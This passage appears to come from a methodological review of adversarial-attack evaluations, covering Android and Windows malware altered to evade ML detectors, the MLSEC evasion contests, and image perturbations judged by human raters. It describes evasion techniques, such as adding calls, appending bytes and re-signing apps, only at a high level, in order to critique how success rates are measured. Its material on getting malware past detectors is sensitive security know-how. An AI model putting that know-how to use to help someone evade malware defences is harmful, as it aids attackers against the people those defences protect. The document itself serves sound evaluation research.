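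Their table gives 48 per cent for AdvDroidZero rather than 47, probably because of rounding. The 28 of 50 is an average over two collections, and an unrounded average of 28.5 would give 57 per cent and a product of 48.

The product is exact if whether an app works does not depend on whether it evades DREBIN, or if the testers measured the 56 per cent only on apps that evade DREBIN, because the calculation requires the share of those apps that work. Neither condition clearly holds. The tested apps came from attacks on several detectors and from both collections, so the share for DREBIN alone may differ.

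Without either condition, the two rates only set limits. Suppose that AdvDroidZero alters 100 apps, of which 84 evade and 56 work. The two groups can overlap in different ways:

| Overlap | Evade and work | Evade but broken | Caught but work | Caught and broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 40 | 44 | 16 | 0 |
| No relation | 47 | 37 | 9 | 7 |
| Largest possible | 56 | 28 | 0 | 16 |

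The valid rate therefore lies between 40 and 56 per cent. For DroidBreaker it lies between 86 and 92 per cent. This range is narrow because both of DroidBreaker's rates are high, so their overlap can vary only slightly.

AdvDroidZero's true rate could be higher or lower than the product. If larger changes both evade more often and break more apps, the product is too high. But AdvDroidZero stops as soon as an app evades, and He and colleagues found that most of its successes against DREBIN needed no more than about 15 queries. The apps that never evade go through all 40, so they may end up with the most additions and the most damage. In that case, working apps would be more common among those that evade, and the product would be too low.

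The install test raises a larger doubt. Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps passed it, yet 42 of the 50 in the crash test ran without a fatal error. That would be very unlikely if the testers had drawn the 50 from all 100 apps, so they probably drew them from those that had installed. If the raw rate of 84 per cent includes apps that cannot be installed, the calculation needs a third factor:

0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.31

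The paper supports both readings. It describes the 100 apps as ones the attack had generated, which would require the extra factor, but it also states that AdvDroidZero "produces" 66 apps out of 100. If the other 34 were failed builds already counted as unsuccessful attacks, the estimate of 47 per cent stands.

He and colleagues reported that AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN 100 per cent of the time with 40 queries, but an appendix shows that it produced 74 evasive apps from 100 pieces of malware. Like Pierazzi and colleagues, they left cases in which the modification tool crashed out of the evasion rate.

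The samples are also small. If the 28 of 50 came from a single random sample, the true share of working apps could plausibly be from 42 to 69 per cent. For DroidBreaker's 46 of 50, the range is 81 to 97 per cent. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the attacks is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

The testers made the same calculation for other detectors. APIGraph treats related Android functions as one, and MaMaDroid looks at how an app's functions call one another. With up to 40 queries, the raw rates and the estimated valid rates were as follows:

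| Detector | Malware from | AdvDroidZero, raw | AdvDroidZero, valid | DroidBreaker, raw | DroidBreaker, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2018 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| Sec-SVM | 2018 | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid | 2018 | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| DREBIN | 2020–2022 | 31% | 18% | 96% | 88% |
| Sec-SVM | 2020–2022 | 33% | 19% | 95% | 87% |
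| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 30% | 17% | 85% | 78% |

Against MaMaDroid, the two attacks have similar raw rates, at 93 and 100 per cent, but their estimated valid rates are 53 and 92 per cent. Each attack's valid rates all use the same average share of working apps, so the table cannot show whether apps altered to evade one detector break more often than those altered to evade another. The limits on the valid rates are also very wide for the newer malware. With 31 per cent of apps evading DREBIN and 56 per cent working, AdvDroidZero's valid rate could be anything from 0 to 31 per cent.

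### Evasion through a new signature

An altered Android app needs a new digital signature before a phone will install it, and the signature alone can affect detection. Scano and colleagues measured this on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27 per cent of the scanners flagged the original malware. Re-signing the same apps without changing their code lowered this to 22 per cent, and the full DroidBreaker attack lowered it to 13 per cent.

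The new signature accounted for about a third of the total drop, and more in some malware families. In the joker family, the average number of scanners that flagged an app fell from 23 to 14 with a new signature alone and to 8 with the full attack.

He and colleagues counted an attack on VirusTotal as successful if fewer scanners flagged the altered app than the original. By that measure, AdvDroidZero succeeded with 71 of the 77 apps for which they obtained results. An app could meet this standard just by being signed again, and the study had no control group of apps that were only re-signed. The new signature is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the average number of scanners flagging those 71 apps fell from 13.3 to 7.3.

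### A comparison run by one of the competitors

Four of DroidBreaker's apps failed the call comparison. Two broke because they contained protection against repackaging, and they also failed when the testers took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged. The other two may have worked, but the recording tool could not reconstruct all their calls. Scano and colleagues describe all four failures as unrelated to their attack but left them in the count.

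The two apps that broke when rebuilt are real failures, because an attacker who has to rebuild an app cannot use one that breaks. The two with incomplete recordings may have worked. If both did, the true figure would be 48 of 50, or 96 per cent, and the estimated valid rate against DREBIN would be 90 per cent instead of 86.

The testers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing rival attacks with their own, DroidBreaker, which they designed together with the test. They do not report checking whether rebuilding or recording problems caused some of their rivals' failures too. If such problems were as common among AdvDroidZero's apps as among DroidBreaker's, they would explain only about four of AdvDroidZero's 22 failures.

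They otherwise treated the competing attacks fairly. They repaired the 2020 attack twice, which raised its result in the call comparison from 0 to at least 32 of 50, and they used the same original apps for all the attacks they ran themselves. ADE's 8 of 50 is not directly comparable, because its apps came from its developers and it received no repair.

Readers of older studies cannot apply a standard correction for missing tests. The strict check cut AdvDroidZero's estimated success against DREBIN nearly in half but lowered DroidBreaker's by only eight percentage points. Install test results would not have predicted such differences either. All 100 of ADE's apps passed that test, compared with 66 of AdvDroidZero's, yet ADE did much worse in the call comparison.

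## Windows programs compared in a sandbox

The Android retests compared one run of each altered app with one run of its original, so chance could make a working app look broken. Researchers who test altered Windows malware face the same problem. Some have run every program several times, and others have tested only programs that behave consistently from run to run.

### Valid, running and still malicious

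A Windows program file begins with a header that describes how to load it. Sections of code and data follow, and the file may end with extra bytes that Windows never loads into memory. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, say that an altered file has to keep its format, executability and maliciousness.

| Level | What the altered file must do | Example of a failure |
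|---|---|---|
| Format | Follow the layout that Windows expects | The header gives the wrong size for a section |
| Executability | Start and run | The code jumps to an address that now holds something else |
| Maliciousness | Do the same harm as the original | The program runs but can't find settings stored in its own file |

Each level requires the one above it in the table. Software can check the format without running the program, and a single launch usually shows whether it starts. For the last level, researchers compare the program with the original in a sandbox.

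### What a behaviour report contains

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually simulated, where researchers can run malware without endangering other machines. It records what a program does in a behaviour report. Reports from Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, list the program's calls to Windows functions, the processes it starts, and any matches with predefined patterns of behaviour, such as access to system files.

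Researchers can compare two reports strictly or loosely. Suppose the original program opens a file, reads it, connects to a server and sends the contents. The altered version makes the same four calls in the same order, with one harmless call in between. It fails if the lists must be identical but passes if additions are allowed. If the altered version instead connects to the server before opening the file, it fails if the order must match but passes if all four calls only have to occur. Ignoring order can be fairer, because a program that does several things at once may make its calls in a different order each time it runs.

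As in the Android retests, malware may act only after the run has ended, or stay inactive because it detects the test environment. The reports for the original and altered programs then match because both are nearly empty, and the altered program passes even though the sandbox recorded no harmful behaviour from either version.

### Five runs of each program

Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, attacked detectors that judge a program by the calls it makes while running. Their attack could only add calls, since removing or changing any might break the program. To check the altered programs, they ran each one five times before the change and five times after it, for up to five minutes per run. The comparison had three steps:

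1. List the calls in each run of the original, with their arguments, and keep only those that occur in every run that recorded any calls.
2. Pool the calls from all runs of the altered version.
3. Count the program as preserved if every call on the list from step 1 is in the pool.

By this test, the altered programs kept their functionality in 89 per cent of cases.

Repeated runs matter because a program's behavior can vary by chance for many reasons besides a server failing to answer. Windows may schedule parallel tasks differently, or other programs may be using the memory. Some malware also lies dormant for a while or chooses its actions at random.

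The extra runs have a benefit and a drawback. Suppose, for example, that an undamaged program has an 80 per cent chance of calling a certain function each time it runs, independently of its other runs.

| Outcome | One run of each version | Five runs of each, with Tarallo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An undamaged program fails because of this call | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ = 0.01% |
| A damaged program that never makes the call fails | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

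With one run of each version, an undamaged program fails whenever the call occurs in the original's run but not in the altered version's. If the program had ten such calls, all independent, it would fail 83 per cent of the time. Five runs of each version almost eliminate these false failures. But the call stays on the reference list only if it occurs in all five runs of the original, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the program would pass even if the alteration disabled the call completely.

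Digregorio and colleagues describe 89 per cent as a lower bound because chance may explain some of the failures. But the test can also pass damaged programs, because a call needs to occur in only one of the five altered runs, and the order and number of calls do not count. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than 89 per cent.

Researchers can estimate the effect of chance by comparing unaltered programs with themselves. Suppose they ran each original ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a match in 95 per cent of cases. If altered programs matched their originals in 89 per cent of cases, then:

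- share that match = share preserved × 0.95
- share preserved = 0.89 ÷ 0.95 = 0.94, or 94 per cent

The calculation assumes that chance differences affect working altered programs as often as originals, and that damaged programs never pass. If a fifth of the damaged programs did pass, the same figures would put the share of altered programs that still work at 92 per cent. If unaltered programs matched themselves only 89 per cent of the time, the test would show no sign of damage.

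Digregorio and colleagues do not report such a control. If runs are independent, their rule should rarely fail an undamaged program, as the invented example shows, and most of the missing 11 per cent would reflect real damage. But the runs may not be independent. The attack needs recordings of the original first, so the altered versions ran later. If a server had shut down in the meantime, the calls that depend on it would be missing from all five altered runs. Running the originals again alongside the altered versions would have revealed such a change.

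Evasion is also harder because a program's behaviour varies between runs, and the attacker plans the added calls from an earlier recording. The planned lists of calls fooled the detector 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran the altered programs again, 57 to 87 per cent of runs evaded the detector, depending on the planning method and how many calls it could add. The paper's reported success rate of up to 99 per cent for real programs comes from 72 of 73 runs in a subgroup where the attack had very few kinds of call to choose from.

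These evasion rates are percentages of runs, while the 89 per cent is apparently a percentage of programs, so they can't be combined into a valid attack success rate. If an altered program crashes early in one run, it leaves a short list of calls, which the detector may well classify as harmless. That run would count as a successful evasion, and the program could still pass the functionality test because of its other four runs.

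### A perfect score under a stricter rule

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, used a stricter comparison and reported a better result. Each altered program had to make the original program's calls in the same order and with the same return values, and could differ only in the calls the attack had added. All 18,000 altered programs passed.

This result is hard to reconcile with variation between runs. If just 1% of programs behaved differently from one run to the next, about 180 of the 18,000 would have failed even if the attack had damaged none. Rosenberg and colleagues do not explain why this did not happen. They had removed programs that look for a sandbox and those with 15 or fewer recorded calls. This would have prevented most matches between nearly empty reports, and it may have left programs that vary less. Their attack placed an extra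 layer between the program and Windows instead of rewriting the program's instructions, which makes damage less likely but does not stop a program from varying between runs.

The researchers also checked directly whether an altered version of one piece of malware, the ransomware WannaCry, still did harm. It still encrypted files, and a detector that had caught the original classified the new recording as harmless. For the other programs, they measured evasion on calculated lists of calls, not on recordings of the altered programs. The study therefore reports how many altered programs worked, but not how many both worked and evaded detection when run.

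### Excluding malware that does not work

*Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack that only adds bytes to the end of each file. The researchers compared VirusTotal's behaviour reports before and after the change and found that the key parts stayed the same for every file in their final collection. They defined the evasion rate as the share of attacked files that both evade detection and still work, which is the valid attack success rate. It averaged between 72 and almost 100 per cent against three detectors.

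The researchers excluded more than 90 per cent of the original samples as nonfunctional. The final collection contained 6,307 files according to the table, whose categories add up to that number, though the text also gives 6,037. Either figure means they started with more than 60,000 samples. Their results apply only to the small share of malware that visibly worked in the test. Some of the excluded malware may work on a victim's computer, since malware that recognises a sandbox can also look nonfunctional.

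The paper does not make clear whether the excluded files already failed before the change or only after it, which could greatly affect the valid rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 files fail and 70 of the remaining 100 evade. The valid rate is 70 per cent if the 900 never worked, since it is then reasonable to leave them out, but 7 per cent if the attack broke them, since they then count as failed attempts.

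### Testing each change on harmless programs

Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, tested changes on harmless programs because malware may hide its behaviour. They took 100 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, made one change at a time, and ran each version three times. They compared the calls, processes and matched patterns with those from a run of the original. A feature counted as preserved if the agreement was at least 95 per cent, and a program passed if at least two of the three features were preserved.

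The researchers chose the 95 per cent threshold so that unaltered programs would reliably match themselves. With this control, which Tarallo lacked, chance is unlikely to explain a large number of failures.

They tested their own tool, AMG, and three earlier ones. The table shows how many of the 100 programs passed after some of the changes. An import is a reference to code in another file.

| Change | Gym-malware | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG |
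|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data added at the end | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Section renamed | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Section added | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |
| Import added | 20 | 42 | Not offered | 66 |

Adding a section does not have to affect a program's existing code, yet the number of programs that still worked after this change ranged from 4 to 98, depending on the tool. Kozák and colleagues found that an editing library used by the two weakest tools, Gym-malware and Pesidious, can make unnecessary changes of its own. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a file works just because the intended change should be harmless.

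Adding data to the end of a program almost never broke it, so most of the files that Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded in their 2020 study had probably failed before the attack.

Testing each change on its own saves time, because the attack does not have to discard broken files later, but it does not show how many files still work after all their changes. The attack by Kozák and colleagues could make up to 50 changes to one file. If failures were independent, three changes that leave 98, 91 and 66 per cent of programs working would together leave only 59 per cent working. Malware may also be more fragile than the programs that come with Windows, for example because it checks its own file for changes.

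The published pseudocode is also looser than the written rule. It adds up matches across all three runs, so a program could pass if a single feature matched in two of them. If the researchers' software worked this way, some programs counted as working may have lost many of their original calls.

### Altered files that nobody ran

Kozák and colleagues listed eleven earlier studies of altered malware and found that seven had not tested whether the malware still worked. Some researchers still rely on changes that they assume will not break the program.

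Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released two sets of altered Windows files, 77,943 in total. Among files whose originals a standard detector had caught, 98.4 per cent in one set and 92.2 per cent in the other evaded it after alteration. The researchers considered functionality tests beyond the scope of the work and relied on tools intended to preserve functionality, though they acknowledged that the resulting files can be faulty. Jureček had also worked on the 2023 tests.

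Pesidious produced 47.5 per cent of the files in the larger set. In the 2023 tests, between 42 and 99 of 100 programs still worked after Pesidious modified them, depending on the type of change. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many of the new files work, because the new files are malware and may combine several changes, but they are a good reason to test a sample.

Košťál and Jureček removed files that were not valid Windows programs, so they checked the first of the three levels. They also compared files without running them and found that Pesidious had returned the same output for different originals 2,475 times and the original unchanged 502 times. They rejected these outputs and used alternatives.

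*Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) also reports no test runs of the altered files and leaves deeper execution testing to future work. The attack used twelve kinds of change designed to preserve functionality. About 105 of the 155 malware files that the detector had originally caught (67.74 per cent) evaded it after alteration.

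They did, however, sort the changes by how likely they were to break a program. The changes they considered safest, which left the file's structure alone, evaded detection 49.68 per cent of the time. The riskiest, which rewrote instructions, never did. The lower figure of about 50 per cent is therefore a more cautious estimate of how often working files could evade detection, although it too is a raw rate until someone runs the files.

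### A contest judged in a sandbox

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition accepted altered malware only if it still behaved like the original when run in a sandbox. In 2019, contestants received 50 malicious files and full access to three detectors, according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. They could score up to 150 points, one for each file that got past each detector. SECRET, a Brazilian research team that took part, says the altered file had to produce the same indicators of compromise as the original, meaning traces of an infection such as new files or contacted servers.

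MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector. These figures don't give an attack success rate, since some people may have registered without making a serious attempt. The winner, William Fleshman, scored all 150 points, which corresponds to a valid attack success rate of 100 per cent under the contest's test. The functionality requirement therefore did not protect these detectors from a determined expert, though Elastic considered none of the detectors ready for commercial use.

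The 2020 contest was harder. Contestants could see inside only one of the three detectors, and the others returned only a verdict on each file. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced that final submissions would again run in a sandbox and that the number of detector queries would affect the ranking. *Against All Odds* (2020) explains that there was also a contest for defenders, whose detectors had to catch at least 90 per cent of malware and flag at most 1 per cent of harmless files.

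The competition's organisers chose malware that left stable indicators in the sandbox, which reduced the problem of variation between runs. About 60 people registered, and five got past at least one detector with working malware, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*.

SECRET reached the maximum score on 6 September, and Ryan Reeves overtook the team in the last hours by using fewer queries. After the contest, an organiser discovered that a software fault had made the system accept every file for the last five days, including files that crashed. During those days, the contest had in effect measured only whether files evaded the detectors. When the organisers corrected the results, SECRET replaced Reeves as the winner. SECRET also had an advantage because it had submitted one of the three detectors.

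The 2019 contest had similar trouble during its first three weeks, when the system marked some working files as broken and some broken ones as working, and several contestants wrongly believed they had the maximum score. An untested sandbox check can therefore distort results in either direction. One way to test the check is to submit an unaltered file and one known to crash.

The organisers kept the sandbox test in 2021, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021). They also added a contest for phishing pages, which had to look the same in a browser after contestants modified them. Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov of the security company Kaspersky won it, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*.

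SECRET (2021) quotes a new contest rule that excluded programs that merely carry the original malware inside them and release it when run. Such a carrier can easily pass a behaviour comparison because the original program still performs all the actions. The rule kept the contest focused on altering the malware itself, but only the organisers enforced it. Real attackers could still use carriers, so results under this rule may understate what they can do.

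## Images altered within a fixed pixel limit

Researchers can check whether an altered program still works by running it. Checking an altered picture means asking people whether they still recognise what it shows, which is slow, so most studies of image classifiers limit how much the pixels can change instead. Researchers assume that changes within the limit are too small to affect what people see. Several groups have tested this assumption with human raters and found that it fails more often than its wide use suggests.

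### Measuring a pixel change

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture has one brightness value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour picture has three values, for red, green and blue. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, list three common measures of a change, known as norms:

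- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the old and new values: square each difference, add the squares and take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

Suppose a picture has four grey pixels, each with the value 100, and an attacker changes it in one of two ways.

| Change | New values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
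| All pixels, slightly | 108, 92, 108, 92 | 4 | √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = 16 | 8 |
| One pixel, more strongly | 116, 100, 100, 100 | 1 | √(16²) = 16 | 16 |

The two changes are equally large by L2, but the second is twice as large by L-infinity, so an L-infinity limit of 8 allows only the first.

Researchers usually write a limit of 8 steps per pixel value as 8/255, because many models work with values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack can raise or lower every value by up to this amount, which is about 3 per cent of the full range. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a labelled collection that researchers often use for such tests, measures 32 by 32 pixels and contains 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That is more than three times 0.5, a common L2 limit for the same pictures. The L2 limit would instead allow an attack to change a single value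 by half the full range.

### Attacked pictures that people also misread

Every CIFAR-10 picture belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, horse, ship or truck. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks on these pictures within the 8/255 limit. They attacked the training pictures and taught the model to give the original labels anyway, a method called adversarial training. They then tested the model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It classified 93.68 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly before the attack and 73.71 per cent afterwards, so it got 2,629 attacked pictures wrong.

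Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret pictures, then classified those 2,629 pictures. For each one, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people were right about 64 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44 per cent. The people's accuracy was 25 per cent lower than on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made many of the pictures harder for people to recognise too.

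Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and they describe two ways this happened. Deceptive pictures, about 284 of the 727 (39 per cent), show something from the wrong class. In one example, a horse has come to look like a dog, and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. Ambiguous pictures show no clear object, because the attack has warped the original or blended it into the background.

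Such small changes can make a picture of a horse look like a dog, probably because a model trained to ignore meaningless changes relies more on the features that people use, so an attack has to alter those features to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures made to fool hardened networks also fooled people more easily. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that they contain little other detail to correct the impression.

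*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), from another group, adds some informal support. It describes a lecture audience that looked at two attacked images and chose the same wrong classes as the model. But two images are very little evidence, and the audience had to choose from a short list of answers.

### The rule for calling a picture valid

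A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one of the three human raters did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 1,902 passed.

The rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Suppose all four raters guess at random among the ten classes with low confidence:

- chance that at least one is right = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent
- chance that at least two are right = 1 − 0.9⁴ − (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) = 5 per cent

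Accepting any picture that one rater got right would therefore let through about a third of completely unrecognisable pictures. Requiring two correct answers would reduce that to one in twenty.

The rule works less well when a picture has two plausible labels. If each rater guessed at random between "horse" and "dog", at least two would be right 69 per cent of the time, and the picture would count as valid. The figure of 727 may therefore leave out many ambiguous pictures. It may also include some that were unclear before they were altered, since people make mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures too. Applying the same rule to the unaltered versions would give an estimate of how many.

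The choice of raters is the study's main weakness. All three belonged to the research team, so they were familiar with the collection and probably knew what the study was meant to test. They worked at home or in their offices, and the web page they used could show how often their answers had matched the model's. Three colleagues also give little idea of how much answers would vary among people in general. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and published some of the pictures as an online quiz so others could add their answers.

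This criticism applies less to the deceptive pictures than to the ambiguous ones. A rater who expects unclear pictures can easily report low confidence, but has to see something in particular to pick the same wrong class as the model from the nine classes.

### What the correction does to the success rate

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid pictures from the test and calculated the model's accuracy again:

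- all pictures: 7,371 ÷ 10,000 = 73.71 per cent
- valid pictures only: 7,371 ÷ 9,273 = 79.49 per cent

The attacker's success fell from 26.3 to 20.5 per cent. But these figures include pictures that the model got wrong without any attack, which a strict attack success rate excludes. They also depend on whether an invalid picture counts as a failed attack or is left out of the test.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
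|---|---|---|
| All errors under attack | 2,629 ÷ 10,000 | 26.3% |
| Errors on valid pictures, with invalid ones removed from the test | 1,902 ÷ 9,273 | 20.5% |
| Errors on valid pictures, with invalid ones counted as failed attacks | 1,902 ÷ 10,000 | 19.0% |
| Errors on pictures that the model first got right | 1,997 ÷ 9,368 | 21.3% |

The last row is the raw attack success rate in the strict sense. The corresponding valid rate is uncertain, because the model got 632 pictures wrong before the attack and the published totals do not show how many of these were valid. Between 1,270 and 1,902 of the 9,368 attacks succeeded with a valid picture, or 13.6 to 20.3 per cent.

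Here too, the invalid pictures were filtered out after the attack, because AutoAttack is not designed to preserve a picture's subject. A valid, misclassified version therefore exists for at least 19.0 per cent of all test pictures.

Removing the invalid pictures does little to narrow the accuracy gap between the model and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46 per cent on all the attacked pictures and 96.46 per cent on the valid ones. The model's accuracy is about 17 percentage points lower in both cases. The second human figure is partly circular, because they chose which pictures to remove partly on the basis of the raters' own mistakes.

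The estimate for all pictures bears on whether anyone could ever solve the benchmark. The researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computing power. They attribute this ceiling to the invalid pictures, because no model can reliably give the original label to a picture that no longer shows the object. The match with human accuracy fits this explanation, but both figures are rough estimates, and the human one assumes that people would have classified all the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly.

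Nobody checked that assumption. The raters saw only pictures that the model got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. If the attack also changed the subject of some pictures that were scored as correct, the model's unchanged answers for those pictures were wrong.

### Changed digits that models still give the old label

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already tested for this opposite error on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They altered each digit to look like a different one, such as an 8 to look like a 3, and checked whether people and models changed their answers.

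In one version of the experiment, every pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the full range, a limit almost ten times as large as 8/255. In the other, the researchers changed only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, but each of those could change by any amount. Forty people judged the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

| Limit | Most common answer was a new digit | At least 70% of raters agreed on the new digit |
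|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| L0, few pixels | 55 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

For 98 of 100 unaltered digits, every rater who saw the digit read it correctly, so poor handwriting explains very little of this. The L-infinity changes hardly affected the models. On the 21 digits that people read differently after the change, every model kept the old label, except for one model that agreed with people on one digit. Some of these models were among the best at resisting attacks within a pixel limit.

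A standard benchmark would score each of those old labels as correct. Invalid pictures can therefore distort a score in either direction. A deceptive horse makes the model look worse, while an 8 that has become a 3 can make it look better. The digit results do not show how often the second error occurs in CIFAR-10, because the pixel limit for digits was much looser and a few strokes are enough to change a digit.

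Photographs can have the same problem under L2. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "tennis ball" that contains a tennis ball and a strawberry. One altered version looks the same as the original but lies at an L2 distance of 24.3. Another no longer contains the ball, yet its distance is only 23.2. Any L2 limit loose enough to allow the harmless change would also allow removing the ball.

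More recent work suggests that resistance to small pixel changes does not make a model categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two hardened models gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model agreed with people about half the time, but the two rates had to average 50 per cent because exactly one model matched each person's choice. Seventeen other hardened models that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

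### Harmless changes outside the limit

A pixel norm compares each pixel only with the one in the same position, so moving a picture slightly can produce a large distance. Suppose four pixels form stripes with the values 200, 50, 200, 50. Moving the stripes one pixel to the side changes the values to 50, 200, 50, 200. People still see the same stripes, but every value has changed by 150, far beyond a limit of 8.

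When Jacobsen and colleagues looked for similar digits, they allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels in 28-by-28-pixel images, because such changes rarely alter which digit an image shows. They used human raters to check that the labels stayed the same.

Testing only changes within the pixel limit can hide a serious weakness. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested a model they had trained against L-infinity attacks on photographs. It classified 55.7 per cent correctly when an attack could change each value by up to 4/255, but only 4.6 per cent when an attack could bend the picture slightly instead. People rarely noticed either kind of change, spotting the first in 11 per cent of cases and the second in 17 per cent.

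### What people notice

The limit is a poor guide to whether people will notice a change, as well as to content. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when people first notice a change. They enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change until it was just noticeable. If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph would be equally far from the original under that norm.

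In a photograph of a cat, people typically noticed a small rectangle of altered pixels when its values had changed by 35 steps, and a large rectangle at 12 steps. In a photograph of a panda, they noticed the large rectangle at 6 steps. An L-infinity limit of 8 would therefore keep changes to the large rectangle below the typical threshold for the cat, but could allow noticeable changes to the panda.

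The researchers also found a way to test all norms of this kind at once. L2 belongs to a family in which each difference is raised to a power p before adding, and the p-th root of the total gives the distance. If a change moves s values by the same amount a, then:

distance = (s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If two changes affect the same number of values, their distances can match only if a is the same. The researchers changed 288 values in the cat photograph, either as scattered dots or around the eyes. People noticed the dots at a median of 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37, so the first distance is about 1.7 times the second for every value of p. People pay more attention to an animal's eyes than to random points, and a pixel norm cannot reflect that. L3 came closest to the human results overall, though three photographs are a narrow basis for recommending it.

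Fezza and colleagues compared 18 measures with human ratings. They had 18 people rate 360 attacked pictures, made from 12 photographs, on a scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The correlation with these ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.914 for L2 and 0.517 for L-infinity, the lowest of all the measures. The pictures ranged from apparently untouched to badly distorted, so the result is not specific to changes near 8/255.

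Laidlaw and colleagues tested that limit more directly. They showed people an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, in random order, and asked whether the two were the same. People called 39 per cent of the pairs different at a limit of 8/255, 11 per cent at 4/255 and 7 per cent at 2/255. They also called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different, so the gap at 8/255 was about 35 percentage points. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that a later survey used 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" image.

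All of these tests let people compare a picture with its original, which few real viewers can do. Even a visible change can also leave the subject clear. The results are evidence against calling changes within the limit imperceptible, but they do not show how many pictures no longer match their original labels.

### LPIPS, a learned distance

By 2020, some researchers were trying to replace pixel norms with a distance taken from a neural network. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which another group had introduced in 2018, became a well-known example. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the calculation has four steps:

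1. Run both pictures through a network trained to classify images.
2. Record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes along the way.
3. Rescale them so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Calculate the L2 distance between the two resulting lists.

If φ(x) is the rescaled list for picture x, the distance between pictures x₁ and x₂ is ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. Two pictures are close if the network processes them similarly, even if many pixels differ.

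Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgments for seven kinds of attack, including pixel changes, recolouring and bending, each at three strengths. With the best network, the correlation was 0.94. This allowed very different changes to be compared on one scale, which pixel norms had not. But the correlation is between averages for groups of pictures, so LPIPS could still be wrong about many single pictures.

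Changes made under the same LPIPS limit were not equally visible either. With a limit of 0.5, people noticed the changes from one attack in 9 per cent of cases and those from another in 27 per cent. One possible reason is that an attack searching for the most damaging change within a limit tends to find pictures whose LPIPS distance from the original understates the visible change. LPIPS also measures how different two pictures look, which is only indirectly related to whether they show the same object.

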